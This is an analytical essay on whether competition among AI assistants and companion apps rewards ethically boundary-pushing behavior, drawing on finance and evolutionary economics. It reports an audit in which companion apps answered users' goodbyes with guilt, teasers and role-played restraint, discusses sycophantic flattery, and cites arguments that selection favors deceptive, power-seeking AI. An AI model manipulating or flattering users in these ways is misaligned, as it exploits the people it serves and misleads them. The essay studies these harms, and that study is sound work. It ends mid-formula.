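# Does competition among AI products reward those that push ethical limits?

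## How competition can change what AI products do

Companies sell artificial intelligence to the public in several forms. An assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. An agent is an assistant that acts for its user, for instance by sending email or buying things. A companion app, such as Replika or Character.ai, centers on a lasting relationship with a character rather than tasks. These products compete for people's time and money. Competition usually gives customers more of what they want, but it may also favor products that flatter, hook or manipulate their users.

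Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging a group only by the members that remain. For example, a list of investment funds with good long-term records omits the funds that closed, and it can include some that took hidden risks and were lucky. Anyone who studies the AI products on sale today to learn what made them successful can make the same mistake.

### Two ways to end a chat

Suppose two assistants do equally good work at the same price. When a user says it is time to go, one replies with a plain goodbye, while the other says there is one more thing to mention, and the user, now curious, stays another minute. The second assistant scores higher on engagement, which is measured use such as daily visits, time spent or messages sent. It is much less clear whether it will also take customers from its rival.

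Some AI companion apps put emotional pressure on users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six apps. They had a language model play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell, and recorded the app's reply, 200 times per app. PolyBuzz responded with emotional pressure 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline average of 37% leaves out Flourish, and the average over all six apps is 31%. The pressure included guilt about leaving early, hints that the character would suffer, teasers, and in some cases role-played physical restraint. This is a dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they would not make if well informed and unhurried.

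The same researchers then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a bot for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. People stayed an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages after the neutral goodbye, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after the teaser. Curiosity explained the teaser's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages under all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. In a hand-coded sample of people who wrote back, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

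That effect is large, but it applies only when users say goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found an explicit farewell in just 11.5% of conversations on Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If the chatbot answered every goodbye with a teaser, and the laboratory result carried over, the average conversation would last roughly 10 to 20 seconds longer. Farewells are far more common in long conversations, appearing in more than half of the longest ones, so the gain would come mostly from the heaviest users.

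### What counts as pushing a boundary

Boundary-pushing behavior is behavior that wins a product use or revenue by approaching or crossing accepted ethical limits. Examples include manipulative goodbyes, sexual content without safeguards, and misleading flattery. Such flattery is a form of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts warrant.

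A trick can gain 80 seconds of use tonight and still lose the customer next month, so the phrase "wins use" in the definition does not settle the question in advance.

It also covers conduct that harms different people, or no one. The teaser at the end of a chat harms the user, if anyone, by taking time they had decided to spend elsewhere. An image tool that undresses a photograph of a classmate harms someone who never signed up for the product. A crude joke, or explicit fiction that an adult asked for, may harm nobody and still offend many people. Users who notice a harm to themselves can leave, but they don't have that reason to leave when the harm falls on a stranger, and may even like the product better for it. Any check then has to come from courts, regulators or public disgust. Offense mostly drives away customers who care about appearances, such as advertisers and large employers.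 A single score for "boundary-pushing" adds these together, so it is a poor guide to how much damage anyone suffers.

### Traits that nobody chose

A product can be manipulative even if its designer did not intend it to be. An argument from economics helps explain why. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) started from the fact that businesses cannot know in advance which decision will bring the highest profit. He argued that companies that make a profit survive and those that lose money disappear, whatever they intended.

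Alchian imagines travelers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be the next day, even though no traveler planned anything, and the travelers still moving will look wise. Wages offer a more practical example. If wages rise and no businessman adjusts his workforce, firms that happened to use less labor now have lower relative costs, so more of them survive and the average firm ends up using less labor. Asking the businessmen would not reveal this change, because each would truthfully say that he had not adjusted his workforce.

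The same could be true of the goodbyes. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and the auditors chose popular characters displayed in that app, PolyBuzz and Talkie. So some of the pressure they recorded may come from characters that amateurs wrote and other users made popular. The audit cannot distinguish this from deliberate company policy, but either source would have the same effect on the market's average product.

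Such traits spread because companies copy each other. Alchian compares imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profit to natural selection. When companies see a rival succeed, they cannot tell which of its features caused the success, so they copy several. They also copy imperfectly, and the resulting changes are sometimes improvements. A trait only has to help a product against existing competitors, so a mildly manipulative product could beat a dull one even if it is far less manipulative than it could be.

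Businesses can also survive by luck, which Alchian discussed at length. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A business that has lasted a century may be like one of those pairs, and nobody can tell without knowing how many businesses started. A companion app's survival for three years is even weaker evidence about its tactics.

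Economists interpret the paper differently. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) reports that evolutionary economists see it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of the idea that firms maximize profit. For AI products, it is safer to draw only the modest conclusion that the products that survive are the ones that fit market conditions, whatever those happen to be. Those conditions might reward manipulation, honesty, or a good deal with a phone manufacturer.

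*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that competition among developers will determine which characteristics of AI systems become more common, and gives the example of an addictive content format that raises screen time. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) concludes that the most successful AIs will be those able to deceive people and seek power, and compares them to a business that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators "without getting caught". If customers, journalists and courts catch enough of the deception, deceptive companies lose their advantage to competitors. The analogy with biology cannot show how often that happens, so the question needs other evidence.

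### Three routes to a different average

The average product in a market is an average weighted by market share, so a product with half the users counts for half of it. This average can change in three ways.

AI products can gain or lose market share without changing. Market share has been shifting quickly. Fortune (2026) reported data from the firm Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in about a year, while Gemini's rose from 14.7% to 25.2%.

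Companies can change their own products by retraining a model on users' ratings or by acting on the results of an A/B test, in which they give different versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare how those users behave.

Finally, products can enter the market or close.

Market selection is the part of the change in average product behavior that comes from some products gaining share or surviving while others shrink or close. If a company makes its own assistant more manipulative and no customers move, the average changes without market selection, even if the company acted out of fear of competitors. The distinction matters because a regulator or a conscientious manager can talk to companies that are changing their products, but persuading companies that already behave well won't stop customers from drifting toward products that were always manipulative.

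### The Price equation

The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, separates these routes exactly. George Price worked it out around 1970, and *The generalized Price equation* (2020) notes that economists have since used it to model the evolution of firms. The version below follows Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*.

Let q be a product's share of the market at the start and q′ its share a year later. Let z be its score on some trait at the start and z′ its score a year later. The mean score is the sum of q × z over all products. Then:

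change in the mean = Σ (q′ − q) × z + Σ q′ × (z′ − z)

The sum on the left is selection: it takes each product's old score and asks only how the shares moved. The sum on the right is change within products, weighted by the new shares. Selection also has a form that is easier to interpret. Write g = q′/q for a product's relative growth, so that g = 2 means its share doubled. Then:

change in the mean = Cov(g, z) + average change within products

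The covariance, weighted by the old shares, is positive when products with high scores tend to grow faster than the market.

Here is an invented market of three assistants, with scores for boundary-pushing behavior on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Assistant | Old share | New share | Relative growth | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 10 | 12 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 20 | 20 |
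| C | 10% | 20% | 2.00 | 50 | 40 |

The old mean is 6 + 6 + 5 = 17. The new mean is 6 + 6 + 8 = 20, a rise of 3.

A lost a tenth of the market at a score of 10, which subtracts 1, and C gained a tenth at a score of 50, which adds 5, so selection adds 4. A's score rose by 2 points on a new share of one half, which adds 1, and C's fell by 10 points on a new share of one fifth, which subtracts 2, so changes within products subtract 1. The overall rise from 17 to 20 does not show that C, the most aggressive product, became considerably less aggressive while its share doubled.

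The split between selection and change within products depends on the choice of weights. If each product's own change is weighted by its old share, change within products is +0.2 instead of −1, selection is still +4, and a remainder of −1.2 belongs to neither, because it reflects products whose share and score changed together. The total is still 3. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, compared several such methods on the productivity of Slovenian manufacturers from 1995 to 2000. The choice of method changed the measured contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth, out of a total of 40 to 50. Anyone who attributes a fraction of a change in AI products to selection should say which weights they used.

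A product that closes fits the Price equation easily because its relative growth is zero, but a new product doesn't, because it has no earlier share to grow from. Melitz and Polanec address this by comparing new products with the surviving ones in the final year. Suppose a fourth assistant arrives with a score of 70 and takes 10% of the market evenly from the other three. The mean is now 25 instead of 20, so entry has added 0.1 × (70 − 20) = 5, more than everything else in the example combined. In a market this young, entry could easily be the largest part of the change in the mean.

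The weights are hard to determine because they depend on how use is measured. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) gave ChatGPT 46.4% of active users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, from Sensor Tower data. In EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), which covers September 2026, ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots and no rival reached 10%. Both can be right, since a person who opens Gemini once a month counts as an active user but adds few sessions. But a change in ChatGPT's behavior would move the average almost twice as much if products were weighted by sessions rather than by users. Weighting by time spent would give a third result. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* put time spent at 17 minutes a day in the ChatGPT app and about 11 in Gemini's.

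Some biologists dismiss the equation as a tautology. Frank, who quotes them at length, agrees that it is a mathematical identity but thinks the complaint misses the point, because an identity can still separate things that people had confused. That seems right, but as an identity the equation only describes a change that has already happened, and doesn't predict future changes or identify causes.

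### What a claim of drift must show

Competition can make AI products steadily more manipulative only if three things are true. Products must differ in how manipulative they are, or there is nothing to select. Being more manipulative must help a product grow or survive. And products that grow because they are manipulative must still be manipulative once they are large.

The companion apps clearly meet the condition of difference: a range from 0% to 59% is plenty.

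Whether the trait raises growth is much less certain. The experiments measured minutes and messages in one sitting, and participants had no rival app to switch to. De Freitas and colleagues also showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app and asked them to rate their intention to stop using it on a 100-point scale. A neutral goodbye scored 46. Role-played restraint scored 74 and a plea not to be abandoned scored 70, so those tactics might well lose a company more than they gain. The teaser, which had produced the longest stays, scored 43, no different from the neutral goodbye, although people rated it as more manipulative. If market selection favors any of these tactics, it is probably the teaser. But stated intentions about an imaginary app are weak evidence of what real customers would do.

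An audit at a single date cannot measure persistence. The worked example shows why persistence matters. C doubled its share while its score fell from 50 to 40. If the score had fallen to 25, the market average would have stayed at exactly 17 despite selection. A company's score may well fall this way as it grows, because it hires lawyers and builds a reputation that it could lose.

A rising average does not by itself prove any of the three. If A, B and C had kept their old shares and each had added 3 points to its score, the mean would also have risen from 17 to 20, without any selection. Even a positive selection figure does not establish the cause. C may have doubled because it was free or had a better voice mode, and merely happened to be manipulative as well. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the equation to economic organizations, points out that it rests on covariances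 alone and presumes no cause. Gemini's gains are hard to interpret for this reason, since Google can put it in front of people through its phones and search engine however it behaves. To show that manipulation caused a product's growth, a researcher needs something close to an experiment, such as a product that changed its behavior while its price and abilities stayed the same. A flat average is also inconclusive, because selection toward manipulation and reform inside companies can cancel out.

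### Who pays, and what they can see

Whether manipulation raises growth depends partly on who pays for the product. AI products earn money from subscriptions, one-off purchases, advertising, and contracts with businesses. *Imposing AI* (2025) notes that users who pay no fee may still provide their data in exchange.

Advertising revenue has the most direct link to time spent, because more minutes leave more room for advertisements. Advertising is spreading beyond companion apps into AI search, as Constantin (2026) described in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Advertisers can see how many people saw or clicked an advertisement, but have little idea what kept them in the chat. With a flat monthly subscription, the incentive to increase time spent is weaker than it looks, because extra minutes add to the company's computing costs and bring in nothing unless they make the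 customer more likely to renew.

The companion audit gives only slight support to the idea that advertising leads apps to pressure users, and its sample of six apps is too small to settle the question. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which pressured users most often, carried advertisements. Chai did too, but it pressured users less than half as often as Replika, which De Freitas and colleagues do not list among the apps with advertisements. Every app except Flourish sold premium extras.

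Subscribers see only the price and their own conversations, so they cannot tell how a different version would have replied or how often the product makes other users feel guilty for saying goodbye. In economics, a shrouded attribute is a cost or harm that buyers do not notice when they choose a product. A behavior that appears only at the end of a long chat, weeks after the free trial, is a good candidate. Business customers can compare products more thoroughly. Before signing a contract, a bank that wants an assistant for its call center can run the same thousand test questions through three products and read the logs. But the bank will test for problems that cost it money, and it may not test whether its customers come to depend on the assistant's pleasant voice.

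Buyers cannot easily observe a tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss, because it usually does not show in a short record. Suppose a companion app has a one in twenty chance each year of a scandal that would close it. It has about an 86% chance of going three years without one, and over that time it would look exactly like an app with no such risk. If its methods also bring in more users, it will look like the better business.

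## How risky funds survive and attract money

Investment funds can carry the same kind of hidden risk as that companion app. Economists have studied funds for decades, with far better data than exist for AI products. A fund pools its clients' money and invests it. The company that runs the fund usually charges a yearly percentage of the total, so it earns more when the fund is bigger.

Survivorship bias and market selection can both make risky funds look successful. People often confuse them, but either can happen without the other. Survivorship bias changes only the record, because failed funds drop off the list. In market selection, clients move their money to funds that took risks and got lucky, which changes the industry itself.

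### What a list of survivors hides

Around 1990, researchers were finding that mutual funds tend to repeat their past performance, which would mean a client could do well by picking last year's winners. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that the same pattern can appear even when past returns predict nothing, if some funds are riskier than others and the data leave out the ones that failed. In their numerical examples, the effect was strong enough to explain the earlier findings.

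In an invented example, half of all funds are steady and earn nothing. The other half gain or lose 20% each year on a coin toss, and any fund that loses 20% closes. After two years, only the quarter of volatile funds that gained 20% both times remain. On a list of the surviving funds, every one that did well in the first year also did well in the second, which looks like skill.

### A thousand fair bets

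Suppose 1,000 funds have managers with no skill. Every year each fund makes its own bet, with a 10% chance of losing everything and a 90% chance of gaining 11.1%. The expected gain is zero, because 0.9 × 1.111 = 1. After five years about 590 funds remain (0.9⁵ = 0.59), and each is up 69% (1.111⁵ = 1.69). If every fund began with $1 million, the survivors together hold about $1 billion, which is what all 1,000 started with. But anyone who looks only at the survivors sees about 590 managers who have never had a losing year.

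So far, the example shows only survivorship bias. If 1,000 cautious funds of the same starting size are added and return nothing, the gamblers hold half of all the money at the start and, on average, half of it five years later, though in fewer, larger funds. If new clients then add 10% a year to every fund that has just made a gain, and nothing to the cautious funds, the gamblers' total after five years is 1.61 times what it was, and their share of the money has risen from 50% to 62%. That increase is market selection, and it comes entirely from the clients' choices.

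The bets also have to be independent. If all 1,000 funds bet on the same event each year, there is a 59% chance that none of them fails in five years, in which case there are no failures to reveal the risk.

The example simplifies one from *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007). Hedge funds are lightly regulated and typically charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of any gains above a benchmark. Foster and Young imagine a manager called Oz, who opens a fund with $100 million and promises to beat government bonds, which pay 4%, by at least ten percentage points. Oz sells contracts that each pay the buyer $1 million if some event with a 10% chance happens by the end of the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. The fair price is $100,000 each. He sells 111 because the $11 million he collects, plus the original $100 million, is just enough to pay every buyer. He then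 puts the full $111 million into government bonds.

In nine years out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund grows to $115.5 million. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million and his clients keep about $4.5 million in interest. Over five years he can expect more than $19 million in fees, and he has a 59% chance of closing the fund without anyone finding out. If the fund crashes, he can start another one under a different name.

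The trick works for any target. A fair bet that multiplies money by some factor has to win with a probability of one divided by that factor. A manager with no skill who wants to beat the benchmark by a fraction α every year for T years therefore succeeds with probability 1/(1 + α)ᵀ. Foster and Young give these figures:

| Faked extra return per year | Clean record after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
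|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

An extra return of three percentage points a year for a decade is enough to establish a fund manager's reputation, and a manager who tries to fake that record will succeed three times out of four.

Clients might try to keep such managers out by making every manager post a deposit, which the manager forfeits if the fund fails. Foster and Young prove that this cannot work on its own. Suppose the deposit is $10 million and the record to be faked is the 69% gain over five years. A manager who could produce that gain would make $6.9 million by investing the deposit privately, so the fund has to offer more than $6.9 million in fees to attract him. The gambler collects the fees 59% of the time and loses the deposit 41% of the time, so he also profits on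 average if the fees exceed $6.9 million. Any deposit large enough to deter gamblers who don't mind risk therefore deters skilled managers too. The published version of the paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, reaches a similar conclusion about delayed bonuses and contracts that reclaim past pay, unless clients can also see what the manager is doing with the money.

Foster and Young also point out that the same strategy works best for a manager whether he is a con artist or sincerely believes in a talent he lacks.

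When a failed fund closes, its clients can also end up paying performance fees on gains that only recover their losses. CAIA, an association for investment analysts, gives the example of a client whose $100 falls to $80 before the fund shuts. The client moves the $80 to a new fund, which gains 25%. That would restore the $100, but the new manager takes $4 as a performance fee. Under the usual contract, the client would have paid no such fee if the first fund had stayed open and recovered.

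### Why lagging managers gamble

Real clients move money into the best-performing funds without fleeing the worst. Sirri and Tufano (1998), in *Costly Search and Mutual Fund Flows*, followed 690 American stock funds from 1971 to 1990. They ranked each fund against others of its type and measured its net inflow the following year, meaning the growth in its assets beyond what its own returns explain. In the top fifth, a move from the 85th to the 90th percentile went with extra inflow worth 8.4% of the fund's assets. A move of the same size elsewhere in the ranking went with 0% to 1.4%, and in the bottom fifth rank made almost no difference.

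Survivorship bias could also have produced this result. The firm that sold Sirri and Tufano their data deleted a fund's whole history when the fund closed, so the data might have been missing the very funds that clients had left. Sirri and Tufano obtained records for 58 funds that closed between 1987 and 1990, counted each closure as an outflow of 100%, and found the same lopsided pattern.

Economists call a reward convex when it rises faster at the top than it falls at the bottom, and convex rewards make gambling attractive. Suppose the manager of a fund heading for the 80th percentile can swap that result for an even chance of finishing first or at the 60th percentile. By Sirri and Tufano's estimates, finishing first brings extra inflow of about 34% of assets, while the lower finish reduces inflow by about 1% of assets. On average the gamble adds roughly 16%, even if the bet earns the clients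 nothing. Volatile funds drew slightly less new money, which offsets a little of the gain.

Managers' own pay can have the same shape. In strategy+business' *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, two economists describe a typical scheme that pays a bonus of a full year's salary for finishing in the top quarter, half a year's salary for the next quarter, and nothing below the median. A manager who is below the median in the autumn has little to lose by taking more risk, unless the results are bad enough to get him fired.

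Early studies found that fund managers adjusted their risk in response to the incentive to attract money. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, treated each year as a contest among 334 growth funds, and found that funds behind at mid-year raised their volatility more in the remaining months than funds that were ahead. Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, compared funds' shareholdings in September and December, and found that funds changed their risk in the way the pattern of inflows gave them an incentive to.

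Later evidence is much less consistent. A survey by Ma, Tang and Wang (2024), *Managerial Incentives in the Mutual Fund Industry*, describes one study that attributed the mid-year effect to biases in monthly data, and another that corrected a different bias and found the effect again. Using daily data from 1999 to 2022, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) found in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that the leaders at the end of June cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to funds in the middle. The funds at the back also cut theirs, by 0.34 points, perhaps because their managers feared losing their jobs. In the paper's model, rivals for a single prize all take as much risk as they can from the start, and only a leader with a large enough lead plays safe later.

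Researchers also dispute whether inflows are lopsided. Spiegel and Zhang (2013), in *Mutual fund risk and market share-adjusted fund flows*, argue that the pattern is a statistical mistake. Clients of some funds react more strongly to returns than clients of others, and pooling the funds can produce a curve even when the relationship between returns and flows is a straight line for each fund. *Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* (2010) treats the curve as real but finds that it flattened after 2000, and that around the same time lagging managers stopped adding risk late in the year.

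This dispute matters more for gambling than for selection. If inflows rise in a straight line with returns, a fair bet leaves a manager's expected inflow unchanged, so managers are no longer tempted to gamble for inflows. But investors still move money to recent winners, including those who won by luck. In the example of the 1,000 funds, the gamblers' share of the money grew even though no manager was responding to an incentive.

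Investors earned lower returns when managers did add risk. *Risk Shifting and Mutual Fund Performance* (Huang, Sialm and Zhang, 2009) examined 2,335 American stock funds between 1980 and 2006. The funds that raised their risk the most later trailed a standard benchmark by 2.6% a year, compared with 0.7% for funds that kept their risk stable. Funds with above-average fees, which earn more from each dollar they attract, were more likely than cheaper funds to raise their risk sharply, and their returns afterwards were worse.

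### Whether markets weed out people who take too much risk

Gambling funds like these 1,000 would persist only if new ones kept opening, since only about five of the 1,000 would be left after 50 years. Milton Friedman similarly argued in 1953 that people who trade on wrong beliefs lose money to better-informed traders until they no longer matter.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991) found an exception in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*. Their noise traders misjudge how much returns vary. If these traders are too small a group to affect prices, they can earn higher expected returns than rational investors who are equally averse to risk. They almost certainly end up owning a large share of all wealth, even though they take too much risk and spend more.

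An investor who underestimates risk can end up richer than one who judges it correctly. Suppose stocks earn 6 points a year more than cash on average, with a volatility of 20%. If an investor keeps a fraction w of her wealth in stocks, her wealth grows over the long run by about 6w − 2w² points a year more than cash, where the second term is the drag from volatility. A cautious investor who judges the risk correctly and keeps half her money in stocks gains 2.5 points. Another investor is just as cautious but thinks the variance of stock returns is half what it is, so he puts everything in stocks and gains 4 points. After 50 years he is typically about twice as rich as she is. He has also carried more risk than he would have accepted had he known the true variance, so his wealth does not show that he was better off. But if he underestimated the variance by a factor of six, he would borrow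 to hold three times his wealth in stocks, and the drag would cancel the whole gain.

*Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) and *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) reached conclusions closer to Friedman's. In their models, prices respond to what people trade, and people choose how much to save as well as what to buy. Markets are also complete, meaning people can trade a contract on every possible event. If everyone is equally patient and the economy's total resources stay within bounds, those with accurate beliefs end up with nearly all the wealth. Someone who overestimates the chance of an event will overpay for contracts that pay out if it happens, and better-informed people will be glad to sell at that price.

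These results rest on different assumptions, so they don't contradict each other. De Long and colleagues hold prices fixed, so nobody can correct the noise traders by profiting at their expense. Blume and Easley show that their own result can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, an optimist may save more than a realist and therefore outlast her.

The market for AI products is far from complete. Someone who can see that a companion app's affection is hollow cannot bet against its users' subscriptions. She can decline to subscribe, which deprives the app of one customer, or she can start a more honest rival, which helps only if users can tell the difference. The theorems in which markets favor accurate beliefs therefore give little reason to expect that competition will remove manipulative products. De Long and colleagues' model does not prove the opposite, because it depends on wealth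 that compounds, and a user's mistaken affection does not compound for anyone.

### Advisers and rating agencies

Two other finance studies cover behavior closer to misconduct than hidden risk is. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) collected the records of every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers with new misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found work in the industry again within a year. The firms that hired them tended to have more misconduct already. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again, and misconduct was more common where customers were elderly or had less education.

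The industry seems to be splitting in two rather than getting worse as a whole. Some firms keep a good reputation to serve customers who check, while others serve customers who don't. Discipline by one employer does not remove the conduct from the market if another employer can use it. A similar split among AI products would barely change the average but could leave the most vulnerable users with the worst products.

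Rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. Moody's and S&P had long dominated the business when Fitch became a serious competitor. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained ground, the two older agencies gave higher grades, and those grades matched market prices less closely and predicted defaults less well. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) objected that Fitch's share varied between industries for reasons that could also affect ratings, and found no link between its share and inflated ratings once they allowed for this. The evidence that competition inflated ratings is therefore suggestive at best. Rating inflation is the closest financial parallel to sycophancy, since the agency tells its customer what the customer wants to hear. But it misleads investors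 rather than the borrower, who knows the grade is generous, while a flattering assistant usually misleads its own customer.

### Where AI products resemble funds

AI products resemble these funds most closely in that their harm can be rare and delayed, but the harm may be rare in a different way. Oz's bet wipes out all of his clients on the same day, so there is nothing to observe until then. A chatbot may instead harm one user in 100,000 each year. With ten million users, that is about 100 cases a year, which the company could find in its own logs if it looked, though outsiders could not. The comparison with funds therefore fits a sudden scandal or a ruinous lawsuit better than steady damage to a small fraction of users.

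Short records are also a problem for judging AI products, and if anything a worse one. ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, so even the best-known assistant has only a four-year record. In Foster and Young's table, a fund manager who fakes ten extra percentage points of return a year still has a 62% chance of a clean record after five years. Companies also replace the model behind an assistant every few months, and the old model's good record is only limited evidence about the new one.

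The rewards for making AI products are probably convex as well. A founder whose companion app becomes a hit can get rich, while one whose app fails can start another, as Oz could, and the investors lose no more than they put in. This is only an argument about incentives, whereas Sirri and Tufano had twenty years of data on fund inflows, and even the curve they found is disputed.

The comparison between funds and AI products begins to fail when customers try to measure what they got. Fund clients can see their gain or loss in the fund's return, and American mutual funds must also show their returns over one, five and ten years beside those of a broad market index. An AI product's daily users and minutes of use measure the company's gain, and they can rise while users become worse off. Companies publish test scores for their assistants' abilities, but users have no standard measure of whether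 six months with a companion app did them any good.

A common standard of comparison would help, but companies can manipulate it, as the fund industry shows. Ma and colleagues describe research in which funds added comparison indexes with poor past returns and dropped indexes with good past returns. They also report that bond funds passed off risky holdings as safe to get better ratings.

AI products are easier to check than hedge funds in one respect, because anyone can open an account and watch how a chatbot behaves, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their audit. Many hedge funds show clients audited gains and losses but not the investments behind them, as Foster and Young note in the 2008 update of their paper. However, nobody audits the outcomes of using a chatbot. This kind of test will also miss conduct that appears only after months of use or only with a certain kind of user.

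The biggest difference between Oz's fund and a manipulative app is who bears the loss and whether they notice it. When Oz's bet fails, as it has a 10% chance of doing each year, his clients see that their money is gone, and the fund closes. A person whom an app has made lonelier may never realize that the app is the cause and may keep paying for it. A manipulative app can therefore go on hurting people indefinitely without closing, unless a third party makes the harm expensive for the company, as xAI has found with the legal exposure from its chatbot Grok.

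## When competition lowers ethical standards and when it does not

The fund industry shows that hidden risk can spread even if nobody means to deceive anyone, but it doesn't show how competition affects a company whose owners would rather behave well. Economists have reached opposite conclusions about that, mostly because they make different assumptions about prices and what customers can see.

### Rivals who cut costs

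In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, Shleifer (2004) assumes that business owners care about ethics but treat it as a normal good, something people buy more of as their income rises. Suppose one shoe factory hires children because they are cheaper than adults, then cuts its prices. Its rivals have to match those prices, so their profits fall and their owners become less willing to give up income for ethical reasons. Some start hiring children too, without having become greedier, and those who refuse may go out of business.

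Shleifer also applies the argument to bribery. An importer who bribes a customs officer to waive a tariff saves money, so competing importers are under pressure to do the same. An importer who must pay a bribe for a permit he was already entitled to has higher costs and therefore reason to complain. The tariff bribe is harder to stop because both sides profit and neither will go to the police. Misconduct that a chatbot's user enjoys is hard to detect for the same reason.

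Among AI products, Shleifer's argument best fits missing safeguards. Age checks, human moderators and months of testing cost money, and a company that skips them can charge less or release its product sooner. Manipulating users who try to say goodbye increases use instead of saving money, but it puts similar pressure on rivals. Similarly, in one of Shleifer's examples, universities run commercial sports programs because the profits help them compete for professors and students.

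Shleifer doubts that moral persuasion does much where competition is fierce. Protesters can get a company like Nike to change because its brand earns it extra profit, but a subcontractor with no profit to spare can't afford to change. He still expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies pay more for ethical behavior and enforce their rules better. That may well be true over several decades, but it does little to help people using companion apps now.

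### Why honesty may not win customers

An honest company could try to win customers by exposing its rivals' tricks. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why this can fail even when advertising is cheap and customers understand the message.

Printers and ink illustrate the argument, here with invented numbers. A printer costs $100 to make. Half of all buyers forget about ink when they choose a printer, and the manufacturer later earns $60 from each of them by selling overpriced cartridges. The other half know about the ink and refill their own cartridges, which costs them $10 worth of trouble. The manufacturer therefore earns an average of $30 per customer from ink, and competition pushes the price of the printer down to $70. The total cost is $130 for unaware buyers and $80 for aware buyers, including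 their trouble, so the unaware buyers subsidize the aware ones.

An honest rival now offers a printer for $100, with ink at cost, and advertises the difference. An unaware buyer who sees the advertisement realizes that she is about to spend $130. She could buy the rival's printer for $100, but she buys the $70 printer and refills the cartridges instead, for a total of $80. Neither company has a reason to educate her, because the honest one pays for an advertisement that wins it no customer and the other loses its profit on her ink.

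Something similar could happen with a free companion app that sells extras. If users who feel guilty or lonely buy most of the extras, they pay for everyone else's free service. A user who learns how the app works can ignore the sales pressure and keep using it for free, so she has little reason to switch to an honest app that charges $10 a month.

The argument depends on how easily an informed customer can protect herself. If refilling cartridges were $40 worth of trouble, the cheap printer would cost her $110 in total, and she would buy the honest one. Ignoring an offer of paid extras is easy, but disregarding flattery is probably much harder, even for someone who knows her assistant flatters people. An honest assistant may therefore have a better chance of winning her over than an honest printer company would.

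### Why competition might make no difference

In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) examine the excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will", which they call the replacement logic. They find it among arms dealers, banks that sell toxic products and doctors who overprescribe opioids. It has three premises: sellers care about ethics but lose market share if they act ethically, they judge their actions by the consequences, and their customers want them to behave badly.

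Customers may want a product that pushes ethical limits because someone else bears the harm, as when a student uses an image tool to make nude pictures from photographs of classmates. They may be giving in to temptation, as when someone sends a chatbot one more message at two in the morning. Or the seller may have misled them, as when a user believes an assistant's praise for a bad business plan.

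Dewatripont and Tirole accept that all this can be true, but find that more competition need not make sellers behave worse. Suppose users enjoy an assistant's flattery so much that they would accept an honest version only if it cost $1 a month less. The owner dislikes the flattery and would give up $1.50 a month per user to be rid of it. If she makes the assistant honest and cuts its price by $1, users find the new offer as attractive as the old one, so nobody leaves. She loses $1 per user but gains something she values at $1.50. The change is worthwhile however many users or rivals she has. If she valued honesty at only 50 cents per user, she would keep the flattery, again regardless of how many rivals she had.

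The general proof follows the same steps. A company chooses a price p and a level of ethics a. Let φ(a) be the discount that customers need in order to accept that level of ethics, c(a) the cost of supplying one customer, and W(a) the good done per customer. The owner cares about that good with strength α. Customers respond only to the net price, p̂ = p + φ(a), which determines the number of sales, D(p̂). The owner's payoff is:

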